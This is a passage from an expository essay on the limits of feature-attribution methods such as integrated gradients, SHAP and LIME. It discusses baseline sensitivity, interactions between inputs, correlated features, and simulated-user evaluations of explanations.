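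Integrated gradients attribute the refusal entirely to debt under the original coding, but entirely to the lack of income and collateral under the new one. This happens because an input of all zeros describes someone with no income, collateral or debt in the original coding, and someone with all three in the new one. Both people would get the loan, but the refused applicant differs from the first only in having debt, and from the second only in lacking income and collateral.

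Kindermans and colleagues ran the same kind of test on handwritten digits, using pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, while gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did not. Integrated gradients did give matching maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value. But when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every image instead of a uniform constant, the checkerboard showed up in the integrated gradients attributions with every baseline they tried.

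A user who knows about the shift can avoid this failure by adding the same checkerboard to the baseline. Every difference and every derivative along the path then stays the same, and so do the attributions. The result is mainly a warning against software that treats zero, or the lowest value in the data, as neutral regardless of what it represents. PatternAttribution, which estimates its reference point from how the data vary, was unaffected by either shift.

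### Inputs that work together

A list of scores has nowhere to put an effect that belongs to a combination. Take the applicant (1, 1, 1), start from (0, 0, 0), and restore some of the applicant's values. The lender's score changes as follows:

| Values restored | Change in score |
|---|---|
| x1, x2 or both | 0 |
| x3, with at most one of x1 and x2 | −1 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 0 |

Suppose a user predicts each change by adding up the scores of the restored inputs. The list (0, 0, −1) is right for every set except the full one, where it predicts −1 instead of 0. No list has a smaller total error. The score for x2 would have to be 0 to describe restoring x2 alone, but 1 to describe restoring it when x1 and x3 are already restored.

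Scoring groups of inputs solves the problem. If {x3} gets −1 and {x1, x2, x3} gets +1, and we count a group's score only when all its members are present, the predictions are right for every set. The debt counts against the applicant unless income and collateral together offset it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It considers functions that add up products of binary inputs, and measures a list's total error over all possible sets of inputs. For a sum of two products that share inputs, it derives a lower bound on the error of any list with one score per input. In the paper's calculations, such bounds grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs. If each product's inputs are scored as a group, the error is zero.

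The paper describes the inputs in these products as correlated, but the proof requires them to act jointly, not to be statistically correlated. The theorems are about networks built to produce their output by adding scores, although the same arithmetic applies when someone adds up scores from another method. A group explanation can also be long. For example, XOR of 20 bits has 1,048,575 terms when written as a sum of products.

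To keep the number of groups small, the paper's proposed system uses a trained component to select up to 20 groups, each with 20% of an image's patches or a text's words. An existing network makes a prediction from each group alone, and another trained component weights the predictions. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier networks of this type. In a comparison test, the existing network received only the 20% of inputs that LIME scored highest. Its error rate on photographs was 33%, compared with 10% for the full image, so LIME's top-ranked inputs often left out something the network needed.

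The final sum is exact because the system computes its output as that sum. However, the component that selects the groups receives the whole input, and the groups' scores do not explain why it selected them.

### Inputs that carry the same information

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists sensitivity to correlated features among the known limitations of Shapley-based attributions. Suppose that income and collateral always occur together among real applicants. One network might learn "income or no debt" and another "collateral or no debt". Both would make the same decision for every real applicant, but for (1, 1, 1) the decision depends on income in the first network and on collateral in the second. Retraining a network could therefore change the explanation without changing its accuracy.

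*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) claims that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the scores of the model it explains. A stable ranking is the same for every model the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking never declares a tie, a meaning of "complete" that is unrelated to sums.

The proof starts with two models, one that scores x1 above x2 and one that does the opposite. A ranking without ties must put one input first, so using the same ranking for both models contradicts one of them. The proof is correct, but the result depends mostly on the definition of stability, which requires a single ranking for models that differ. The theorem doesn't show that a ranking is wrong about the model a lender uses. It also concerns each input's average importance over many cases, not the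 reasons for one decision.

The paper uses Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check its theorems. This check confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real training. For boosted trees, a common type of model, the theory predicts that when two inputs have a correlation of 0.95, the model uses one about ten times as often as the other. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. The paper also misreports Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that no method can have both completeness and linearity, although SHAP has both.

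The practical warning is more persuasive than the word "impossibility" suggests. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings of the inputs in 68%. They propose training at least 25 models, averaging the input scores and reporting ties where the models disagree about the order. This suits a researcher who wants to know which inputs help predict an outcome. It is less suitable for an applicant whom one network refused, because an average over 25 networks may not describe that network.

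### What scores have helped people do

These theorems rule out guarantees that hold for every model in a large class, but they do not imply that attributions are useless. Attributions may be much more reliable on a trained network than on the constructed examples. Some methods, for instance, got nearly perfect results on the networks with planted words. Whether a list of scores helps also depends on what the user is trying to do.

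Chen, Johnson and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). For each task, they trained a separate model, called an agent, to answer the same questions as a human participant, given the same information. If the agent does well with one type of explanation and badly with another, only the first contains usable information for the task. They compared the agents with people, using an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal for one task and their own experiments with online workers for the other two.

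The explanations included generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input. The table shows the human participants' average accuracy and the agents' accuracy in the largest setting that Chen and colleagues report for each task.

| Task | Information given | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
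| | no explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Predict whether raising an input raises the output | LIME | 99.7% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | no explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | model's output only | 67% | 41% |

The fault in the last task came from missing ages in an income dataset. For 10% of the people with high incomes, the age had been replaced by the average, 38. SHAP and GAM explanations showed this in plots of many cases, and participants who saw them did significantly better than those who saw LIME scores or only the model's outputs.

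LIME was the only explanation that significantly helped people predict the effect of raising an input. This fits the results of Bilodeau and colleagues, because LIME approximates the model near the case being explained, while SHAP compares that case with a baseline that may be far away. The evidence that LIME helps people predict the model's output is weaker, because the margins of error with and without it overlap.

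The human experiments were small. Those that Chen and colleagues ran themselves had 20 participants per explanation. People did much worse than the agents, even when the explanation contained nearly everything needed to answer. An agent's success therefore shows that the explanation contains the information, but people may still fail to use it.

The impossibility theorem concerns a user who sees the attributions for only one case, so it is consistent with SHAP's success with the faulty data. Attributions for many cases can reveal much more. The three small networks in the example all give x = 2 an attribution of 1, but at x = 2.1 their attributions are 1.05, 1 and 0.9, which shows that the first score is rising, the second is flat and the third is falling. Because these networks have only one input, the change in attribution equals the change in score, so the user could have learned the same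 thing by running each network at both points.
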